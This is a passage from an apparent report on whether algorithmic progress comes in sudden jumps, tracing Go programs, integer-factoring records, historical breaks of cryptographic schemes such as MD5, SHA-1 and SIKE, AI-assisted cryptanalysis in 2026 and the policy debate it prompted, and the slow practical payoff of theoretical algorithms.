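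DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs. Brundage argues that a forecaster should have expected so much more staff, data and hardware to produce a result above the trend. These extra resources weaken AlphaGo as an example of one clever idea producing a huge jump in playing strength. The jump was still huge, however, and a forecaster with only the ratings of earlier programs could not have known that a large company was about to enter the field.

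AlphaGo also kept improving after its first victories, unlike chess programs after Rybka 3. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to that year, more than thirty years after programs passed the level of human beginners. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie five months earlier, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

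## Factoring large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Factoring records go back to the 1970s and are easier to interpret than chess ratings, because anyone can check a result with one multiplication. Mathematicians also have formulas for how the running time of the main methods grows as numbers get larger, so researchers can estimate what faster machines alone would have achieved.

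Multiplying 23 by 79 is easy, but recovering 23 and 79 from their product, 1,817, takes a search. Trying one divisor after another, a computer testing a trillion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to factor a 100-digit product of two 50-digit primes. Better methods also slow down as numbers grow. In *RSA_numbers*, Stamm-Wilbrandt timed the program msieve on one desktop processor at about an hour and a half for a 100-digit number and almost 14 hours for a 110-digit one.

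RSA encryption, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, relies on this difficulty. Each user publishes a number made from two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with the number, but decrypting it requires the primes. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The number in each name is its length, usually in decimal digits but sometimes in bits, so RSA-768, which has 232 digits, is smaller than RSA-240. Keys in use today should have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

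### Looking for two squares

One old method looks for a square that exceeds the number to be factored by another square. For 1,817, the search starts at 43, the first whole number above the square root, and succeeds on the ninth try, because 51² − 1,817 = 784 = 28². So 1,817 = 51² − 28² = (51 − 28) × (51 + 28) = 23 × 79. For a large number, the search would usually take far too long.

Sieving methods combine failed tries instead. Two of the first five tries give:

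43² − 1,817 = 32 = 2⁵

47² − 1,817 = 392 = 2³ × 7²

Neither 32 nor 392 is a square, but their product is 12,544, or 112². The product of 43² and 47² is also a square, 2,021². Because each pair differs by exactly 1,817, the two products differ by a multiple of 1,817:

2,021² − 112² = (2,021 − 112) × (2,021 + 112) = 1,909 × 2,133

Neither 1,909 nor 2,133 is a multiple of 1,817, so each must be divisible by one of 1,817's two prime factors. Euclid's method for finding common divisors, which is fast even for huge numbers, gives 23 from the first and 79 from the second. If either had been a multiple of 1,817, the combination would have been useless, and the program would have tried another.

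For a large target, the program first chooses a list of small primes. It then collects "relations", which are tries whose results break down completely into primes on the list, and looks for a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times. The program can find relations without dividing every result by every prime. For example, the result for 44 is 119, which is divisible by 7. The results for 51, 58 and every seventh number after that are then also divisible by 7, so the program can mark them off, the step that gives sieving its name.

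### Two sieves and their crossover

The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, works much like the example. Its results have a little over half as many digits as the target, and numbers that long rarely break down into small primes. The number field sieve grew out of an idea that John Pollard circulated in 1988. It replaces each result with two smaller numbers, one of them in an extended number system that includes a root of a chosen equation. Both must break down into small primes, but for a large enough target they do so more often than the quadratic sieve's single longer number does.

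Leaving out lower-order terms, the number of steps needed to factor a number N is:

quadratic sieve: e^( (ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2) )

number field sieve: e^( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is proportional to the number of digits. The exponent grows roughly with the square root of the number of digits in the first formula and with the cube root in the second. However, the factor of 1.923 puts the number field sieve at a disadvantage on small numbers.

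| Digits | Quadratic sieve (steps) | Number field sieve (steps) | Advantage of the number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | about 3 times slower |
| 124 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | none |
| 155 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 times faster |
| 200 | 1 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 30 times faster |
| 250 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²³ | 270 times faster |
| 617 | 1 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 800 million times faster |

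The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve as the record-setting method close to the calculated crossover between the two. In 1994 a large group of volunteers used the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit number, and in 1996 the number field sieve took the record with a 130-digit number.

The number field sieve was a major theoretical advance, but it produced no jump in the record. At first it was barely better than the earlier quadratic sieve on the numbers people could factor, and its advantage grew as the numbers got larger. According to the formulas for the two methods, the number of steps the number field sieve needs to factor a 250-digit number would let the quadratic sieve factor a number of about 211 digits. The newer method had therefore added about 39 digits by 2020, when the record reached 250. That gain equals about seven years of progress at the long-run pace of 5.5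 digits a year, but it was spread over a quarter of a century.

A recent test supports the first formula, although the omitted terms could matter. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) describes a version of the quadratic sieve for GPUs. On one type of GPU, this version factored the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds and the 155-digit RSA-155 in about 700 hours of GPU time, or 49,000 times as long. The formula gives a ratio of about 33,000. RSA-155 seems to be the largest number anyone has factored with the quadratic sieve, though it had already been factored with the number field sieve in 1999.

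The second formula long rested on unproven assumptions. In November 2026, Google's AI system Cogentic proved a running time of the same type without those assumptions, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. The best running time proven before then dated from 1992 and was of the same type as the quadratic sieve's. Cogentic's proof doesn't make factoring faster in practice, as the security executive Charles Guillemet pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

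### The record up to 2020

In the early 1970s, the largest numbers people could factor had about 20 digits. By the end of 2009 the record was 232 digits, set when Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues factored RSA-768 (Scientific American, *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored*). Grace put the pace at about 5.5 digits a year. The series excludes numbers whose special form makes them easier to factor. One such number, with 307 digits, took about 100 years of computer time, while an ordinary 200-digit number had taken about 50, according to Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007).

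Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from algorithms, because the people who set records could use as much time and as many machines as they liked. From 1990 to about 2010, the processor time behind each record rose roughly ten-thousandfold. Researchers stated these times in years on a processor of a standard speed, so the rise includes the effect of faster chips. The processor time doubled every 18 months, close to the pace of hardware, so Grace thought the series might show roughly what people could factor in a fixed amount of calendar time. She would have preferred to know how many digits were feasible with a fixed amount of computing. She also considered comparing the actual processor times with the times expected for numbers of that size, but found it hard to settle on a reasonable expectation.

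The running-time formula for the quadratic sieve gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from better methods. The 1990 record, set with the quadratic sieve, was 116 digits. With ten thousand times as many steps, the same method would have reached about 167 digits. The record in 2009 was 232 digits, a gain of 116. Computing power therefore accounts for about 51 of the added digits, and better methods account for about 65, a little over half.

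By the two formulas, the switch to the number field sieve accounts for only about 33 of those 65 digits at the size of RSA-768. The rest may come from refinements to the sieves, or from constant factors, which the formulas leave out and which differ between the two methods. The ten-thousandfold figure is also approximate, since Grace had to convert between two units of processor time. The calculation shows that algorithms contributed a substantial share, in line with her findings for chess and Go, but it is too imprecise to determine whether that share was a third or two thirds.

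Progress then slowed. The record rose from 232 digits in December 2009 to 250 in February 2020, or less than two digits a year. Every record in this period used the number field sieve, which makes a comparison with its formula more reliable. The 200-digit number, factored in 2005, took about 50 years of computer time. RSA-250, the 250-digit number, took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records. That is 54 times as much, compared with about 170 times under the formula. Better software and faster cores together therefore reduced the computing time needed by a factor of only about three in fifteen years. Faster cores could account for most of that reduction, but the 2005 figure is rough, so software may have contributed more.

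Fewer people may also have been trying to set records, because the challenge and its prizes ended in 2007 and a new record was expensive. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" and should cost roughly three times as much as RSA-250. A gap in the record can therefore mean that nobody chose to pay for the computation. This is less of a problem with solver benchmarks, because testers run every new version.

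### The records of 2026

RSA-250 held the record for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Sixteen days later Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of a 270-digit number, which he had found with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The table gives the costs listed by *Is RSA broken?*

| Number | Digits | Date | Computing time |
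|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which has 270 digits too but is slightly smaller than RSA-896.

Lu and Weis both used the number field sieve, and had AI agents help adapt the open-source program CADO-NFS to run on GPUs. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu's computation collected nearly 14 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and ended with a table of 656 million rows. Sieving took more than three quarters of the GPU time. Lu valued the whole computation at about $414,000 and estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best methods previously known to the public.

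It is hard to say whether this was progress in hardware or in software. Thomé estimated that RSA-260 would have taken about 8,000 core-years on ordinary processors, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores. The older program could not use GPUs for the heavy computation, and the new code is written for them, so a time-leap test would have little to compare. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Weis wrote that the work had not meaningfully sped up the number field sieve itself. But large numbers of GPUs had been available for years, and the factoring record did not benefit from them until somebody rewrote the program. The record then gained the benefit of years of GPU development within a month, whereas the number field sieve's advantage had appeared gradually as the numbers grew.

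Even so, the jump was moderate at most. From the end of 2009 to RSA-260, the record grew by about 1.7 digits a year. Gaining the ten digits between RSA-260 and RSA-896 in sixteen days was a discontinuity of about six years at that rate, or less than two years at the older rate of 5.5 digits a year. Since RSA-250, the record has grown by an average of about three digits a year, faster than in the 2010s but slower than before 2010.

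Security watchers quoted by Campus Technology in 2007 expected 1,024-bit RSA keys, which have 309 digits, to be the next hurdle. Nobody had publicly factored the challenge number of that size by the start of December 2026. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring it would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years at the same efficiency. Google DeepMind's AI agents have since found a cheaper way to factor such keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The number field sieve formula gives about 35 billion times as much work for a 2,048-bit key as for RSA-896.

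## Sudden breaks of cryptographic schemes

The factoring record has grown steadily enough for engineers to choose key lengths decades ahead, but other cryptographic schemes have failed within months or even days. These sudden breaks happen when someone finds a method that reduces the computation needed to defeat a scheme so much that existing computers can do it. Several breaks have been far larger than any jump in chess or Go.

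### Security in bits

A scheme has n bits of security if the cheapest known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work, which helps as much as doubling the speed of the hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, then:

years of hardware progress = 2 × (bits before − bits after)

A recent example is HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that reduces the number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Hardware progress would have taken 52 years to match this 26-bit reduction, a factor of 67 million.

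AI Impacts' formula normally subtracts the years since the last record. That step is unnecessary here because faster hardware had already delivered the expected progress for those years, and the 26 bits came on top of it. The conversion assumes that attackers relied on hardware alone. If mathematicians were already reducing the computation needed for an attack every year, the 26-bit drop represents fewer years of progress.

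A large drop is not always a break. The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack.

### The knapsack scheme

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key schemes. Like RSA, it uses a public key to encrypt and a secret one to decrypt. It is based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 2, 3, 7, 14. The owner of the secret key disguises such a list, for example by multiplying each number by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 29, which gives 20, 1, 12, 24.

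To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits the sum, 56. An eavesdropper must find which public numbers add up to 56. The owner multiplies 56 by 3, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and gets a remainder of 23. In the easy list, 23 is 2 + 7 + 14, the first, third and fourth numbers, so the message is 1, 0, 1, 1.

The best general method for breaking the Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem needed about 2⁵⁰ steps when the public list had a hundred numbers. In 1982 Adi Shamir avoided the general problem by searching for any multiplier and divisor that would turn the public list back into an easy one. His search used a new method for integer programming with few variables, and it was fast even for long lists. Merkle and Hellman had also proposed disguising the list several times over. Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984, with an attack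 that could handle forty layers in about an hour on a Cray supercomputer.

Shamir and Richard Zippel had given some warning in 1980, when they showed that the scheme was weak if an attacker learned the divisor. The general problem is as hard as any in a large class that includes SAT, but this was never evidence that it was hard for the disguised lists the scheme used.

### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. If an attacker can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one file is also valid for the other, even if the first is harmless and the second is harmful. With a fingerprint of n bits, trying random files produces a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, has 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision was supposed to take about 2^64 attempts.

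In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions that took about an hour to find on a large IBM computer. Their method needed about 2³⁹ operations, compared with 2⁶⁴ for a brute-force search. That 25-bit reduction equals 50 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers had found a flaw in MD5's central component in 1993, and Hans Dobbertin found a more serious one in 1996, after which experts advised designers to use other hash functions. But neither flaw gave a collision for the full function, so the practical damage came in one step. Later refinements cut the time to seconds on a laptop.

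SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint was supposed to take about 2⁸⁰ operations. In February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed 2⁶⁹. The reduction was equivalent to 22 years of hardware progress, at one doubling every two years, but the attack still required too much computation for anyone to carry out. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual collision in 2017, using about 2⁶³ operations, or 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time. Over those twelve years, better methods had cut the number of operations by another factor of 2⁶, and faster hardware had made the remaining computation feasible.

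The break of SHA-1 was predictable once the first attack was public. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that a collision would cost about $173,000 by 2018, within reach of organised crime. A forecaster could have come close to that estimate in 2006, but not in 2004.

### Discrete logarithms in 2013

Raising 3 to the fourth power and dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 13. Recovering the exponent 4 from 3, 13 and 17 is a discrete logarithm problem, which is hard enough to protect messages when the numbers are large enough. Some designers replaced ordinary remainders with small-characteristic fields, where adding 1 to itself two or three times gives zero, because this makes the arithmetic fast.

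In 2012 a Japanese team set a record by solving the discrete logarithm problem in a small-characteristic field with 923-bit elements, which took 148 days on 252 processor cores. In February 2013 Antoine Joux solved it for 1,778 bits. A rival group led from Dublin reached 1,971 bits eight days later and 6,120 in April, and Joux reached 6,168 in May. The last computation took about 550 core-hours, roughly 1/1,600 of the time used for the 2012 record, although the field had nearly seven times as many bits. Both groups chose fields with a convenient form, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement from the new methods.

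In June, Joux and three colleagues published a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. The following year, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel examined a scheme that its designers had rated at 128 bits of security and estimated it at about 59. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it would take 138 years to produce the same 69-bit loss. The loss came from several steps within eighteen months, each building on the last. Don Coppersmith had shown in 1984 that these fields were easier to attack than others, and the most widely used systems avoided them.

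### Rainbow and SIKE

Large quantum computers could break RSA and most other public-key schemes now in use, so in 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, started a competition for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand such computers. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, became a finalist in 2020. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours. There had been more warning than for most breaks, because Beullens had already weakened Rainbow in 2020 and cryptographers had broken several related schemes.

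The cryptographic scheme SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between elliptic curves. NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its standardization process in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that some variants of the scheme were unsafe because users publish extra information about the path, but his method did not work on SIKE itself. Within weeks of the 2022 attack, other mathematicians had shown that longer keys would not help.

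The table converts the losses into years. The figure for SIKE is based on an hour on one core, which is roughly 2⁴³ processor cycles. The years are approximate because the operations counted differ between schemes.

| Scheme | Bits before | Bits after | Years of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, 2004 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
| SHA-1, first attack, 2005 | 80 | 69 | 22 |
| SHA-1, refinements, 2005–2017 | 69 | 63 | 12 |
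| Small-characteristic scheme, 2013–2014 | 128 | 59 | 138 |
| SIKE, smallest version, 2022 | 128 | about 43 | about 170 |
| HAWK, smallest version, 2026 | 64 | 38 | 52 |

AlphaGo's jump, by comparison, was worth six to thirteen years.

### How often schemes break

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how common breaks are. NIST's competition gives a better estimate, since the list of candidates was fixed before anyone knew which would fail. In a 2023 paper, *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein found that 33 of the 69 schemes that entered in 2017 were easier to break than their designers had promised. Attackers found 21 of these failures in the first round, which lasted just over a year, and 12 more among the 48 survivors over roughly the next four years, or about 7% of the survivors a year.

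Bernstein had designed some of the candidates and often criticised NIST's choices, but his count is easy to check. He counts a scheme as broken even if it lost only part of its security and longer keys could have repaired it. Of the 15 schemes that reached the third round in 2020, two were broken within about two years, Rainbow on a laptop and SIKE on a single processor core. A third, GeMSS, lost much of its security.

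Older schemes have done much better. RSA dates from 1977, and the best public attacks on it have improved only as fast as factoring. The US encryption standard DES, also from 1977, fell mainly because its 56-bit keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one after another. AES, which succeeded DES as the standard in 2001, has no known practical attack. Together the three schemes have gone more than 120 years without a sudden collapse, though people still talk about them partly because they lasted. A new scheme that has survived a year of public attack is still much riskier than one that has lasted for decades.

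### Is codebreaking a special case?

A forecaster might object that we can learn little about other software from cryptography. Designers choose schemes that resist every known attack, and if a known method gradually weakens a scheme, they lengthen its keys or abandon it. Only a new idea can then break the scheme, so progress against it almost has to come as a surprise. Nobody designs aircraft scheduling problems to be hard to solve. Also, few people may have studied a new scheme carefully.

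This explains much of the failure rate in NIST's competition. It explains the break of MD5 less well, since MD5 was thirteen years old and widely used on the internet when Wang's team found collisions.

The objection also relies on the fact that a codebreaker either recovers the message or learns nothing. This cannot explain the sudden breaks, because the table measures how much computation an attack needs, which can fall gradually, as it did for SHA-1 after 2005. In most of the other cases, the computation needed fell suddenly.

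Many useful abilities have thresholds as well. Suppose an AI agent has to get a hundred steps right to finish a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes 37% of its tasks, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A modest improvement in reliability turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Steady progress can therefore have sudden practical effects, which is a weaker claim than saying that progress itself is often sudden.

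The SAT formula that became 16,000 times faster to solve between 1994 and 1996 shows that sudden gains of this size also happen outside cryptography. The work needed to solve it fell by about 14 bits, a larger reduction than Wang's first attack achieved on SHA-1. Nobody designed the formula to resist SAT solvers but, like the broken schemes, it had structure that earlier methods couldn't use. Breaks are therefore a reasonable guide to how much progress is possible on one narrow problem with undiscovered structure, but a poor guide to average progress across many tasks.

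### What AI systems found in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not made generally available, found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green stressed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack on SIKE also drew on an old theorem.

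The model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES that scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, or 15 to 19 years of hardware progress. That is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but the attack has no practical use, because it still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

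Green expected AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against ciphers like AES. Cipher designers deliberately make their ciphers messy and hard to untangle, but a public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical structure with a secret way to reverse it, and people have found only a handful of suitable ones. Too few mathematicians have studied even the oldest of these to rule out a good attack that nobody has found yet. Pimpale (2026) gave a similar warning in September in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. Others were less worried. On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, offered a reason to suspect that the AI companies were not keeping encryption breakthroughs secret.

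Four days later US officials announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's classified networks to speed up the move to post-quantum schemes. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the schemes or disclose their methods or the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot yet calculate how large the jump was.

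Many people confused these findings with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The companies say the two are unrelated. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote that the published attack would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe" in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

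Cryptographers tried to identify the undisclosed weakness from the NSA's guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, but accepted 384-bit curves and RSA. He inferred that the smaller curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers but may be barely practical. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, read the guidance the same way. It had surprised him at first because he expected the newer, less studied post-quantum schemes to be more exposed to AI. Bellovin took the guidance to suggest that AI had made no progress on factoring. That is too strong, because Google DeepMind's agents had found a more efficient attack on 1,024-bit RSA keys.

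If Valsorda is right, the break would affect a well-established scheme. Mathematicians proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and the NSA urged people to adopt it in 2005. A 256-bit curve was supposed to offer 128 bits of security. As an illustration, if the new attack took 2⁸⁵ operations, the loss of security would equal 86 years of hardware progress. No official source has confirmed Valsorda's inference.

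### The dispute over pausing the research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

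VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies complied, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that all three had paused. It also reports that new rules could require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

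A pause could give organisations time to replace vulnerable schemes before anyone develops a working attack. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. But replacing a scheme does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wants companies to disclose dangerous findings carefully but to keep looking for them. She argues that discoveries in mathematics will not stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Soghoian also thinks that telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). Geller reports that industry and independent experts expect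 controls to harm national security (*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026).

The strength of their case depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, which suggests that any group with a strong enough model could have done so. Groups with weaker models may still need considerably longer, in which case even a short pause could cover much of the time needed to replace the most important systems.

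## Famous theoretical breakthroughs and when they paid off in practice

Most famous results about algorithms took a long time to change what people could compute, and some never did, unlike attacks on cryptographic schemes, which take effect as soon as someone runs them. A forecaster who dates progress by when theorems were proved can therefore record a speedup decades before programs run faster, or one that never happens in practice.

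Theorists judge an algorithm mainly by its asymptotic running time. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces this habit to the mathematician Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 used the word "good" for an algorithm that was far better than trying every possibility. Later theorists took "good" to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Edmonds had warned against applying such a standard rigidly, and pointed out that nobody knew whether the simplex method would meet it. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps meets this standard but is useless. Theorists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster only on problems too large to arise in practice.

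### Two front-page methods for linear programming

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always solves linear programs in polynomial time, and the *New York Times* reported the result on its front page.

In the workshop example, the ellipsoid method starts by drawing an ellipse around all the plans that might be best and testing the plan at its centre. If that plan uses too much plywood, the method discards the half of the ellipse where plans use even more. If the plan is feasible, it discards the half with lower profits. It then draws a new ellipse around the remaining half and repeats the test. With two products, each new ellipse has about 23% less area than the last.

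With 1,000 variables, however, each step removes only about 0.05% of the volume. Determining every variable to one more decimal place takes about 4.6 million steps, and each step updates a table of a million numbers. The simplex method usually needs a few thousand steps on a problem of that size. It is extremely slow only in rare cases, while the ellipsoid method usually takes nearly as many steps as in its worst case. The ellipsoid method became an important tool for proving theorems, but never a practical way to solve linear programs.

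Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method also made the front page, this time with a claim about speed as well as theory. Karmarkar, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, said it was about fifty times faster than simplex on large problems. Other researchers could not check this because AT&T kept the details of its program secret. In 1988 the company began selling the program with a dedicated computer for up to $8.9 million, but found few buyers.

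In 1986, Philip Gill and colleagues showed that Karmarkar's method was closely related to barrier methods that researchers had tried in the 1960s and largely abandoned. Programmers could then combine the new theory with the older work, and they found better variants within a few years. The method also depended on good software for solving large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero. Commercial solvers had fast barrier methods by the early 1990s. On Bixby's airline problem, the barrier method easily beat the original simplex method but lost to the improved dual simplex. Karmarkar's result improved practical solvers within a decade, though partly by prompting the developers of simplex programs to improve them.

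### Gomory's forty-year wait

Ralph Gomory showed in 1958 how to generate cutting planes automatically from the solution of a linear program and proved that enough of them would always lead to the best whole-number solution. Early tests were disappointing, and for decades most specialists considered the cuts useless in practice.

One reason was rounding error. A cut often depends on rounding a limit down to a whole number, as when the workshop's limit of 4.5 pieces became 4. If the true limit is exactly 5 but small arithmetic errors make it 4.9999999, rounding down gives 4 and the cut removes valid plans that may include the best one. The risk grows when a solver computes new cuts from old ones. Another reason was that programmers added the cuts one at a time and relied on them alone, so progress often slowed to almost nothing.

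In the mid-1990s Egon Balas, Sebastián Ceria, Gérard Cornuéjols and N. Natraj got good results by adding many of Gomory's cuts at once and then using branch and bound to finish solving the problem. By then the dual simplex method could also re-solve the LP quickly after each round of cuts, which early solvers could not do. Commercial solvers adopted Gomory's cuts in the generation that began in 1998. In later tests of CPLEX, switching off these cuts alone made the solver about two and a half times slower.

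### Calculating a crossover

A matrix is a table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but with 18 additions instead of four. The method also works when each of the four entries is itself a matrix, so a program can cut large matrices into quarters and repeat the process on the smaller matrices. Repeating it until the pieces are single numbers takes about n^2.81 steps in total.

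The crossover size is where the saved multiplication pays for the extra additions. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions:

ordinary method: 2n³ − n²

Cutting the matrices into quarters once leaves seven ordinary multiplications of half the size and 18 additions of half-size matrices:

Strassen, one level: 7 × (2(n/2)³ − (n/2)²) + 18(n/2)² = 1.75n³ + 2.75n²

The two counts are equal at n = 15, so Strassen's method needs fewer operations for matrices with 16 or more rows. On a real computer, an operation inside a well-written matrix multiplication takes very little time, because the processor uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Adding two large matrices uses each number only once, so the processor spends most of the time waiting for data. If each of the 18 block additions takes k times as long per number as an operation inside a multiplication,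 the crossover moves to n = 18k − 3.

| Relative cost of a block addition (k) | Crossover size (rows) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 20 | 357 |
| 100 | 1,797 |

Even on matrices far larger than the crossover size, Strassen's method saves at most one multiplication in eight each time the matrices are split. It also loses some accuracy to rounding. Cray and IBM offered it in their mathematical libraries around 1990, but most programs still use the ordinary method.

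Later improvements in matrix multiplication had even less practical effect. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists exponents falling from Strassen's 2.81 to 2.376 in 1990 and 2.3712 in August 2026. The algorithms behind the lower exponents are galactic, meaning they are faster only on matrices too large to arise in practice.

### When the old method is good enough

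In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the AKS test, the first that always determines in polynomial time, without unproven assumptions, whether a number is prime. Encryption programs often need large primes, but they don't use AKS, because the Miller–Rabin test, which makes random checks, had been available since the late 1970s. A number that is not prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing 40 is less than one in 10²⁴.

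For a number of 1,024 bits, an improved version of AKS needs on the order of 1,024⁶, or 10¹⁸, operations. Forty rounds of Miller–Rabin need about 4 × 10¹⁰, 27 million times fewer. Mathematicians who want proof that a number is prime use a method based on elliptic curves. It is much faster than AKS in practice, although nobody has proved that it always will be.

### The fast Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about N² steps for N samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N steps. For 1,024 samples that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million. By 1967 engineers were using it widely enough for a journal to devote a special issue to it.

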